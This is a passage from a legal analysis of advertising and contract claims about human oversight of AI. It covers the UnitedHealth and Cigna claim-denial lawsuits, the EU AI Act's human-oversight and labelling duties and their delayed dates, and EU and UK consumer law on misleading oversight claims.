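The plaintiffs could still argue that the estimate influences decisions before a physician is involved, because it helps determine when a coordinator reviews the case. But influencing when a case is reviewed is different from influencing the outcome. Their case is much stronger if they can prove that the medical directors felt bound by the estimate.

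UnitedHealth has a separate argument against the good-faith claim. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing summarising each side's case, it argued that the implied covenant of good faith does not apply where an express term already covers the conduct. If the court agrees, the outcome will depend on one sentence in the plan documents.

No court has decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which ran to 18 September 2026, included no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action. By then, Elkins had extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

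### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Nobody disputes that doctors signed the denials in the Cigna case. The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", flagged claims where the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches.

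Cigna answered that PxDx was simple software for matching billing codes and did not use AI. It said the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that nobody went without care because the review took place after treatment. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that software cut off care, but a patient could still receive an unexpected bill, and the answer does not explain what a doctor contributes to a review in 1.2 seconds.

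Members sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), their lawyers describe the case as a challenge to mass denials "without meaningful medical review". Cigna argued that the members had alleged no facts to support their claim of an illegal scheme, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

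In March 2025 the court dismissed some claims and let others continue. The remaining claims seem to rest mainly on ERISA, the federal employee benefits law, which lets members enforce the terms of an employer's health plan. Courts usually defer to a plan administrator's interpretation if the plan gives the administrator discretion. But the judge appears to have accepted, at this early stage, that Cigna may have abused its discretion by treating a doctor's sign-off on PxDx's results as the medical director's decision that the plan required.

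By August 2026, only two named plaintiffs remained, and both sides used a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to ask for more time. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) they wanted to extend, issued in April, already scheduled arguments over class certification until February 2027.

### Whether a signature is enough

Whether a physician's signature satisfies a promise of physician involvement depends first on the verb in the contract. If the contract says a physician will "sign" or "approve" each denial, a quick signature may be enough. "Review" suggests that the physician looks at something, and "make decisions" suggests that they could have decided otherwise. Courts generally interpret unclear insurance terms against the insurer that wrote them, so a member has a good argument that a promise of a physician's decision means more than a signature.

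Cigna's best counterargument is that a doctor can make a decision in advance. If a group of doctors agrees that a certain test is never appropriate for a certain diagnosis, another doctor may have nothing to add when a claim fits that rule exactly. This is persuasive for a true mismatch of codes, but weaker if the patient's records could reveal an exception, because a doctor who never opens them cannot find it.

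UnitedHealth's promise that physicians "make decisions" is hard to reconcile with review that is only a formality. But a physician can decide quickly and still exercise judgment, so a court would want to know what information the physician could see and whether they ever disagreed with the AI. Some laws define real human involvement more precisely than these contracts do.

### Proving a loss

Customers who prove a breach must also prove the loss it caused, or they may recover only a token sum. The *Lokken* plaintiffs could claim compensation for harm caused by the breaches, but UnitedHealth would answer that a physician working alone would have denied the same care. To resolve that dispute, the court might have to decide what care Medicare covers, a subject that Judge Tunheim held state law cannot regulate.

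The other theory avoids this problem. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because a plan in which software makes the decisions is worth less than one in which physicians do. An economist would have to estimate the difference. Many Medicare Advantage members pay no premium beyond the standard Medicare one, so any overpayment may be small for each of them.

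UnitedHealth has also raised the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. Medicare Advantage insurers submit their pricing to the federal government each year. The plaintiffs objected that this defence came far too late, but Elkins allowed it on 1 September 2026, and it now appears in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The plaintiffs cite an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine did not protect an insurer that had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator.

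### What a business buyer could claim

The *Lokken* plaintiffs could sue for breach of contract because UnitedHealth's promise was in the document that set out their coverage. A slogan on a website is usually not part of a contract, but a business that bought an AI product because of one might claim breach of an express warranty.

Almost every US state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods. Under section 2-313, a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller need not use the word "warranty" or intend to give one, but mere praise does not count. "A nurse checks every summary before delivery" would qualify if it helped form the bargain. "Overseen by clinicians" might, but a hospital suing over it would have to persuade a court that the phrase meant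 more than occasional supervision. Courts have often applied Article 2 to packaged software. They are less consistent about online subscriptions, and a human review service looks even less like goods. If Article 2 does not apply, the hospital would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

The vendor's standard terms are likely to be the hospital's main obstacle. They may include one clause making the signed document the entire agreement and another confirming that the hospital did not rely on any other statement. Together these clauses can defeat a warranty claim based on a brochure, and often a fraud claim by a business with its own lawyers. They don't stop the FTC or a state attorney general from acting over the same brochure. A vendor also can't easily use a general disclaimer to cancel a specific promise in the contract itself. A hospital that wants the nurse's review should have the sentence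 about her copied into the contract, along with the share of summaries she checks and when she checks them.

Under Article 2, damages are usually the difference in value between what the seller promised and what it delivered. Suppose the hospital pays $500,000 a year for the program with nurse review, and a comparable program without review costs $300,000. Its basic loss is $200,000 a year, even if no patient comes to harm. If an unchecked summary leads to a malpractice settlement, the hospital could try to recover that too, but software contracts commonly exclude such losses and cap the vendor's total liability. The hospital must also notify the vendor within a reasonable time after it discovers or should have discovered the breach. That could be difficult when the missing nurse worked for another company and the hospital never saw her logs.

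## The EU AI Act: human oversight as a product requirement

UnitedHealth's members can sue over who made the decisions about their care because the company made them a promise about it. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of certain AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, whatever the makers promise in their marketing. The Act is mainly a product safety law and hardly regulates advertising, but some of its duties depend on whether a human is involved, which gives companies a legal reason to exaggerate human involvement.

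The Act entered into force in August 2024. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The amendment changed the date from which companies must follow Article 14, on human oversight. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the article's wording did not change.

The Act divides most duties between two parties. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer uses it in its own work. If a software company sells an employer a program that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

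### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The second is through Annex I, which lists EU product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of those laws and needs an outside assessment before sale.

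The program that ranks applicants falls under Annex III. The hypothetical hospital program does not, because the annex does not list summarising medical records. The hospital program would still be high-risk if EU law treated it as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Otherwise, the Act would not require the clinical oversight that its maker advertises.

The first of the article's five paragraphs requires the system to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, including through suitable screens and controls. A panel of experts who approved the design before launch and never met again would not satisfy this requirement. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter interviewing the ten top-ranked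 applicants without ever looking at the rest.

Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both, so it can comply without employing any reviewers.

Paragraph 4 lists what the design must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

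| Ability | What it could mean for the ranking program |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems | The recruiter knows that the program handles career breaks badly and can see when its rankings look odd |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong | The program reminds the recruiter of this tendency and shows past cases in which it ranked people badly |
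| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter can find out what a score of 72 means and what it rests on |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can interview someone whom the program ranked last |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | The recruiter can halt the screening without losing any applications |

The Act requires awareness of automation bias, which may not be enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. An on-screen warning may satisfy the wording of paragraph 4 but leave much of the problem unsolved.

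Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two such staff must each confirm the match before anyone removes the visitor. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

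This is the only part of Article 14 that requires people to confirm an output before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, it may be enough to have a person on the loop, who watches and can step in. A company that advertises "human oversight as required by the AI Act" is therefore not promising that anyone reads each result.

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, describes Article 14 as a standard of capability, which requires that a human be able to override the system and not merely be present. Bauer also argues that a regulator can verify this capability no better than a client can, because both can observe only procedure, such as whether somebody received training. That seems too pessimistic, since a regulator could test the overseers with planted errors. But Bauer is right that a training certificate proves little about what a reviewer will do under a heavy workload.

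### What the provider and the deployer must each do

Article 13 requires the provider to give customers instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that describe the oversight measures, including any tools that help people interpret the output. Before selling the system, the provider must also prepare technical documentation that shows the system meets the Act's requirements and assesses the human oversight it needs, and must keep that documentation up to date.

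Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not mention time, but a recruiter who has one afternoon to review six hundred applications may lack the necessary support, because that is not enough time to read them.

Vendors such as Workday, Intuit and StackAI advertise oversight by their customers' own staff, which fits this division. A vendor that employs its own reviewers offers more than Article 14 requires. A customer with a high-risk system could perhaps assign oversight to those reviewers, but would remain responsible for their competence and authority.

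Some deployers must also describe their oversight to the authorities. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using most Annex III systems, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights, describe how they will carry out human oversight, and notify the national authority of the results. A bank that uses AI to score credit, for example, must formally describe to a regulator the same loan officer role that it describes on its website.

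The Act barely regulates advertising. If promotional material mentions that a high-risk system meets the requirements for the CE mark, the EU's sign of product conformity, it must also give the identification number of any outside body that assessed the system. No article makes it an offence to exaggerate human oversight in an advertisement. Suppose the vendor of the ranking program writes "recruiters can see the reasons for every score" when they cannot. If the sentence is in the instructions for use, it breaches Article 13, which requires those instructions to be correct. If it is only on the website, it does not by itself breach the Act, although the missing feature might breach Article 14. EU consumer law, which the Act leaves unchanged, could still apply to the website.

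### How the sales pitch becomes part of the "intended purpose"

Many of the Act's duties depend on a system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in its instructions, technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials and statements". Claims on a provider's website can therefore affect which rules apply.

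Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product with many uses counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples promote that use. A company that sells a tool for building AI agents would find it hard to argue that recruitment was never an intended purpose if its website shows an agent screening job applicants.

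Mentioning a human in the advertisement would not change that result. In the European Commission's view, human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, so it "has no effect" on whether Annex III covers the system. A program that ranks job applicants remains covered even if a recruiter can overturn every ranking. The Commission's draft is therefore stricter than Bauer's reading of it, which is that it denies an exemption where the human cannot overturn the output.

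A provider can benefit from overstating review because conditions of use are part of the intended purpose. If the sales material says that "a recruiter reviews every ranking before acting on it", the provider can assess the program's risks on that assumption. The risks will then look smaller, and weaker built-in safeguards may seem adequate. If an employer rejects applicants without review, the provider can argue that the employer misused the product.

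This argument has limits, because providers must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. A vendor that advertises its program as a way to process six hundred applications in an afternoon can surely foresee that some recruiters won't read them all.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Providers can gain more from Article 6(3), which exempts an Annex III system that does not pose a significant risk of harm. The provider makes the first assessment of that risk. If the exemption applies, neither the provider nor the deployer has to follow the Act's rules on the design and use of high-risk systems, including Articles 13, 14 and 26.

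The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate files.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by making a finished text clearer.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".
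- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment, such as indexing documents.

Only the condition about patterns mentions human review, but the human's role also matters to the other conditions. The European Commission accepts that the type and degree of human involvement can help show that the AI's task is procedural, preparatory or a mere improvement. It adds that a provider cannot qualify for the exemption simply by requiring human involvement. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

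The draft's example of a preparatory task is a system that gives an official the laws and internal guidelines relevant to a benefits decision. If the system also recommended a decision for the particular applicant, its task would no longer be preparatory, even if the official made the final decision. "A human always decides" is therefore a weak argument for this exemption, which depends on how much of the assessment the AI has done before the human starts.

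The draft is most demanding about "proper" human review, which must be "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer has to consider the system's result together with the various elements that the first person took into account. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that detects anomalies in a teacher's grading. Suppose it flags an essay that received a much lower mark than the teacher's past marking would suggest. A colleague who rereads the essay and the teacher's comments before changing the mark has probably reviewed it properly. One who clicks "accept" beside a suggested mark has not, and the software shouldn't be suggesting marks in the first place, because the draft allows it only to inform. (Data protection law has its own test of whether human involvement in a decision is real.)

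Vendors have an incentive to describe the AI as doing clerical work and the human as making the careful judgments. Many hiring tools can't avoid high-risk status this way, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk when its use is listed in Annex III. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance to predict their job performance. A program that ranks applicants in this way cannot qualify for the exemption from high-risk status, even if a recruiter reviews every application in full.

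Providers that claim the exemption must document their reasons before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and hand over the assessment when an authority asks for it. The authority can also reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The provider's marketing could be useful evidence here. For example, an assessment that describes a tool that only sorts files would contradict a website that promises to "find your best candidates in seconds".

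### The exemption from labelling AI-written text

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that text was generated or manipulated by AI if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

A news site that expects readers to distrust an AI label has a reason to claim that its editors review everything. Suppose it publishes 300 AI-written articles a day and employs one editor. Working eight hours without a break, the editor has 96 seconds for each article. That might be enough to notice an absurd headline, but hardly enough to check a quotation. Article 50(4) does not define how thorough the review must be, so the site could argue that a quick look is still "a process". The better reading is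 that review must involve some real control over the content, because the provision lists editorial control as the alternative to review.

If the exemption applies, the site needs no label, and readers are unlikely to learn that AI wrote the text. If the site had no review process, it would be in breach for publishing without a label, even if it never told readers that a human had checked the articles. Article 50(4) is therefore the provision under which nonexistent human review leads most directly to a violation. The exemption covers only text, so realistic fake images, audio and video need disclosure even if an editor has approved them.

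### What applies now and what comes later

Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13, 14 and 26, have not started. They were due on the same day for Annex III systems, but the amendment, National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports, took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline. The new dates are:

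- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the program that ranks job applicants
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices

The EU postponed the rules because the technical standards and the bodies that assess products were not ready, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment. Other parts of the Act remain in force. The bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025, and two more, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The duties for makers of general-purpose AI models also apply, as does Article 4, which requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Those measures could include training for people who oversee AI, but the amendment weakened the article, which used to require a sufficient level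 of literacy.

Article 14 may not apply to many older products for years. According to the European Commission's draft, the high-risk rules apply to systems on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

Advertising and consumer law already apply to anyone who promises a human fallback. Bauer overlooks this in concluding that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether such a fallback is real.

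### Fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fines, which national authorities or courts impose. For most companies, the limit is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, it is the lower of the two. The amendment extended the lower limit to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps, except for fines for prohibited practices.

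| Violation | Maximum fine | Large company with €2 billion turnover | Start-up with €4 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a prohibited AI practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €280,000 |
| Breaching a provider's or deployer's main duties, or Article 50 | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €120,000 |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €40,000 |

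The fine for misleading information comes closest to punishing a false claim of human oversight, but it protects regulators and the bodies that assess products. A vendor does not risk this fine by telling customers that "experts check every result", but it does if it repeats the claim to an authority that asks how the oversight works. The fine also covers incomplete information. If an authority asks what share of the results the reviewers check, a vendor could be fined for a reply that describes their qualifications but omits that they see only 2% of the results, even if everything in the reply is true.

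When it sets a fine, the authority must consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, how many people the violation affected, and whether the company cooperated.

### Standards and guidelines on oversight

Article 14 is written in general terms, and companies are waiting for a technical standard to make it specific. Once the EU has officially listed a harmonised standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed in October 2025 to speed up the delayed standards for the Act and have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the responsible committee warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus.

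The draft standard on oversight appeared in August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), DIN being Germany's standards institute. It is for companies that put AI systems on the market, in any sector. The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories:

- retrospective review, after the system has acted
- intervention when an alert goes off
- continuous monitoring

It also covers how quickly people need to react, what happens when they are overloaded, and cases where no human could intervene in real time. One clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 mentions. If the categories survive, a company might be able to follow the European standard on human oversight by having people review results only afterwards. Buyers who think "human oversight" means somebody checks first could be badly mistaken about such a product.

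According to DIN, the public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026. A committee would have to resolve the comments very quickly to publish a final standard by the end of the year. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a separate international draft with guidance on human oversight of AI.

The Commission's guidance is also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but the Commission published its draft on 19 May. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance software firm Secure Privacy. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They cover only classification, but the Commission has promised further guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, which should include Article 14.

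### Whether "AI Act compliant human oversight" is misleading

Suppose that in December 2026 the vendor of the ranking program advertises "AI Act compliant human oversight". The claim can be true even though nobody has to comply with Article 14 for another year, because a company can meet a requirement early. Article 95 even encourages companies to apply the high-risk requirements voluntarily to systems outside the high-risk class. If the vendor has built and tested all five of the abilities in Article 14 and written accurate instructions, the claim is true, and employers need to know this before signing a contract that will run past December 2027.

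The claim is more vulnerable because some employers will assume "compliant" means that an official body has inspected the product. None has, and for most Annex III systems none will have to, because the Act lets providers assess themselves. Without a final standard or Commission guidelines on Article 14, the vendor can only base "compliant" on its own reading of a general text. The vendor could avoid most of the problem by writing "designed to meet Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies from December 2027", but it would still need evidence that the design does so.

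The case against the phrase is stronger for a system outside the high-risk class, such as a chatbot that suggests recipes. The Act does not require human oversight of such a chatbot, so a vendor with no reviewers and no controls could truthfully say that it meets every oversight requirement that applies to it, because there are none. But a customer would reasonably understand the phrase to mean that the law requires oversight of the chatbot and that the product provides it, and both beliefs would be wrong. If the vendor had voluntarily built in the controls that Article 14 describes, only the belief about the law would be wrong, and whether that mattered would depend on how much customers cared about legal backing.

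A vendor that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption and uses the phrase would be telling the authorities that its system is too minor for Article 14 while using Article 14 to sell it. Both statements can be true if the vendor follows the article voluntarily, but an authority might well re-examine the exemption.

Marketing that promises "oversight" can also mislead because a vendor cannot deliver compliant oversight by itself, and this will remain true after December 2027. Article 14 governs what the provider builds, while Article 26 requires the employer to assign competent people and give them authority and support. An employer that believes the product covers both may neglect its own duties and be fined. "Includes the oversight controls required by Article 14; you must assign trained staff to use them" is less appealing as marketing, but it makes the employer's remaining duty clear.

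## EU and UK consumer law: the duty to produce evidence

The AI Act leaves most advertising about human oversight to consumer law. The main EU statute is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which requires every member state to pass and enforce matching national rules.

The Directive protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. A hospital is not a consumer, so suppose the vendor of the summary program also sells an app to patients. For €10 a month, the app turns a patient's medical records into a plain-language summary, and the vendor advertises it as "overseen by clinicians".

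### When a claim misleads

Article 6 prohibits misleading actions. A claim breaches it if it is false, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though every word is correct. The deception must concern a subject the article lists. Human oversight falls under several of these, including the way the trader carries out a service, the trader's qualifications, and the main features of "tests or checks carried out on the product".

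The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Judges and officials decide for themselves how such a person would typically react, and they don't need a survey. As under Section 5, the difficult case is the doctor who reads 2% of the summaries a week late. The vendor would argue that a circumspect adult knows €10 a month cannot pay for a doctor to read everything. That argument is stronger under EU and UK law than before the FTC, which protects any significant minority of reasonable readers. It is weaker if the vendor aims the app at a particular group, such as people just diagnosed with cancer, because the court must then consider the average member of that group.

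The claim must also be likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. The term covers keeping a product as well as buying it, so a false claim on the app's renewal page could meet this test. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that deciding to enter a shop is a transactional decision, so opening the app for a free trial is probably one too.

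The Court held in *CHS Tour Services* (2013) that a misleading claim is unfair even if the trader took proper care. An Austrian travel agency had advertised that it alone could book certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had promised it exclusivity, then broke the promise without telling it. A vendor that pays a contractor to review summaries, and believes the reviews take place, would be in the same position if the contractor was not doing them.

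Article 7 prohibits misleading omissions. A trader may not leave out, hide or obscure information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if doing so is likely to change that decision. Courts must consider the space available and what the trader explains elsewhere. The vendor could therefore put the 2% figure on a linked page, but this would not help much if the banner gave the opposite impression.

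The same articles cover hidden human work. If the vendor calls the app fully automatic while contract staff read patients' records, it makes a false claim about how it provides the service. If it doesn't mention the staff, liability under Article 7 depends on whether patients need to know about them, and most would surely want to know who reads their medical history.

Italy's competition authority has already applied these rules to an AI company. In June 2025 it opened a case against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot developer, for failing to warn users clearly that its model could generate false information. DeepSeek promised clearer warnings in Italian, and the authority closed the case without finding an infringement. The case concerned inadequate warnings about errors rather than claims of human oversight, but the two are related because a patient who doesn't know that the summaries may contain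 errors has little reason to ask who checks them.

### Article 12

Usually only the vendor knows what its clinicians do. Article 12 responds to this problem by requiring member states to give their courts or authorities two powers in civil and administrative cases:

1. They can require a trader to produce evidence that a factual claim is accurate, if this seems appropriate in the circumstances and after considering the legitimate interests of the trader and any other party.
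2. They can treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader produces no evidence or if they find the evidence insufficient.

Suppose the vendor makes its slogan more specific: "A clinician checks every summary." A consumer authority asks for proof that this was true in March, when the app produced 9,000 summaries. The vendor has deleted its logs, but it can show that it employed three nurses for 160 hours each that month. At three minutes per summary, they could have checked 9,600. This shows that the nurses had time to check every summary, but not that they did.

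If the authority had to prove deception, it would probably lose on this evidence unless a nurse came forward. Article 12 lets it treat the claim as inaccurate if it finds the vendor's evidence insufficient. An honest vendor with poor records might also lose, which is a drawback of the rule, but that vendor chose to make the claim and could have kept the logs at little expense.

Article 12 does not settle what a claim means. If the vendor had said only "overseen by clinicians", the authority would first have to decide what the average patient understands by that. Proof that the company employs three nurses would be enough under some interpretations but not others. The authority must also find that the claim is likely to affect consumers' decisions. Because the powers are discretionary and the Directive leaves the burden of proof to national law, the vendor with the missing logs might win in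 one country and lose in another. The vendor could also object that its logs contain patients' data, although it could usually meet the demand by removing the names.

Unlike the FTC's reasonable basis rule from the Pfizer case, Article 12 sets no date by which the trader must have gathered the evidence. A vendor could still win if it reconstructed its March reviews from the nurses' emails after the authority wrote to it.

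Article 12 also helps more people than the comparable power in California, which only public officials can use. Member states must let people and organisations with a legitimate interest, including competitors, sue or complain to an authority, and Article 12 applies in those proceedings. A competitor that pays nurses to read every summary has a good reason to ask a court to order the vendor to produce its logs. The competitor does not have to prove loss, intent or negligence to get an order stopping the claim.

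### Fines and business buyers

Member states set their own penalties for purely national cases. For infringements that authorities in several countries pursue together, a 2019 European Union directive requires each country to set a maximum fine of at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned. If the vendor earned €30 million a year in those countries, a national authority could fine it up to €1.2 million, or more where national law sets a higher maximum. If the authorities cannot establish the turnover, €2 million replaces the 4% figure, according to the European Parliament's summary.

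The hospital has weaker protection. Directive 2006/114/EC prohibits advertising that misleads business customers, and it contains almost the same evidence rule as Article 12, so a court could also demand the vendor's logs in a case about the hospital program. But it covers only advertising, has no equivalent of Article 7 on omissions or of the list of banned practices, and does not provide for a 4% fine. Member states may protect businesses more fully, and some do. Neither directive is well suited to a shareholder's claim, and the consumer directive's preamble excludes communications aimed at investors, such as annual reports.

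### The greenwashing rules as a model

"Overseen by clinicians" and "environmentally friendly" are both attractive, vague claims that a buyer cannot check. The EU addressed vague environmental claims in *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which amended the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The new rules have applied to traders since 27 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent publication of Directive 2024/825 on empowering consumers for the green transition* (2024).

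Some of the new rules extend Annex I, a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. For these, an authority need not show that the average consumer was likely to be misled or to decide differently. One addition bans generic environmental claims unless the trader can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance, for example by meeting the EU Ecolabel standard. The EU's amended text defines a claim as generic if the trader does not specify it "in clear and prominent terms on the same medium". "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but the ban does not apply if the packet also states that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources.

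The blacklist also bans sustainability labels unless they come from a public authority or a certification scheme. A scheme must be open to all traders on fair terms, consult experts and stakeholders about its requirements, and be able to withdraw the label. A competent third party, independent of both the trader and the scheme's owner, must monitor compliance. In a webinar reported by CosmeticOBS, an official of the French consumer authority pointed out that the law had not defined a label until now.

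A separate rule, outside the blacklist, covers promises about the future. According to Climate Change Laws of the World's summary, *Directive (EU) 2024/825 on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition* (2024), such promises are misleading unless the trader backs them with public, verifiable commitments and a "detailed and realistic implementation plan".

A law on human oversight claims could copy all three rules:

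| Environmental rule | Possible rule for human oversight |
|---|---|
| No generic claim without proof of excellent performance | No "human in the loop" or "expert-reviewed" unless the same page specifies who reviews, what share of outputs, and whether before or after they take effect |
| No label without independent certification | No "human verified" badge unless an independent body checks the reviewing |
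| No promise about the future without a public plan | No "full clinical review by 2028" without published steps and dates |

Under the first rule, the vendor could not write "overseen by clinicians" alone, but could write "overseen by clinicians, who check 2% of summaries each week". An authority could enforce the rule by reading the page, without having to argue about what the average patient thinks "overseen" means.

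There is a fair case against such a rule. The European Commission acted on environmental claims after a study published in 2020 classed about 53% of the claims examined as vague, misleading or unfounded. Nobody appears to have made a comparable count of oversight claims. Human oversight also has no equivalent of the EU Ecolabel, and the European standard is still a draft. Without an official mark to rely on, a company with excellent reviewers would have to fit the details into every advertisement or say nothing about oversight. A detailed claim could also satisfy the rule and still mislead, such as "A clinician checks 100% of summaries" when each check takes two seconds.

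Technology companies would argue that existing law is sufficient. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association, opposed new digital consumer legislation, arguing that EU consumer law rests on flexible principles and that safeguards on human oversight are "already guaranteed". Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*, reports that Apple, Google and TikTok made the same general argument. DIGITALEUROPE is right about the principles, since Articles 6, 7 and 12 already cover the app. Its claim about safeguards is too strong, because Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply until December 2027, and then only to high-risk systems.

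The label rule seems the easiest of the three to justify. A badge suggests that an outsider has checked, and requiring that check puts little burden on companies that only describe their reviewers. The ban on generic phrases would be easier to defend after a few cases had shown that Article 12 cannot deal with them.

One item that the 2024 directive added to the blacklist bans traders from presenting something the law requires of every product in a category as a special feature of their own offer. The ban is not limited to environmental claims. A company that sells consumers a high-risk AI system after December 2027 could break it by advertising the system's Article 14 controls as an advantage over competitors. But most buyers of such systems are businesses, so the rule may seldom matter.

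### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which would apply directly without national legislation. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) carries over the existing rules on misleading actions and omissions. It adds rules on manipulative design, influencers and other digital practices, but appears to have none aimed at advertising claims about human oversight.

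The proposal does cover AI agents that make purchases for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that consumers would have to choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a price they set), or none. If a company is paid for proposing a contract, its agent would have to ask for confirmation whatever the consumer chose. A slogan like "you approve every purchase" would be easy to check against the agent's settings. The rules would also cover agents under human oversight, so a company could not avoid them by employing supervisors.

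The European Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the largest cross-border cases, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposed regulation, which would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

The European Commission could also extend the blacklist without new legislation, but only the part on digital practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that this power should cover the whole list. As drafted, it would probably not allow a ban on generic oversight claims, because these are ordinary advertising statements that could appear on a poster as easily as in an app.

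### The UK: large fines and a rule about prior evidence

The UK's rules came from the same Directive, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 kept most of them when it replaced the earlier regulations in April 2025. A British court would therefore ask much the same questions about the patients' app: what the average consumer would understand, and whether that would affect a decision. The EU adopted its 2024 greenwashing amendments after the UK had left, so they do not apply in the UK.

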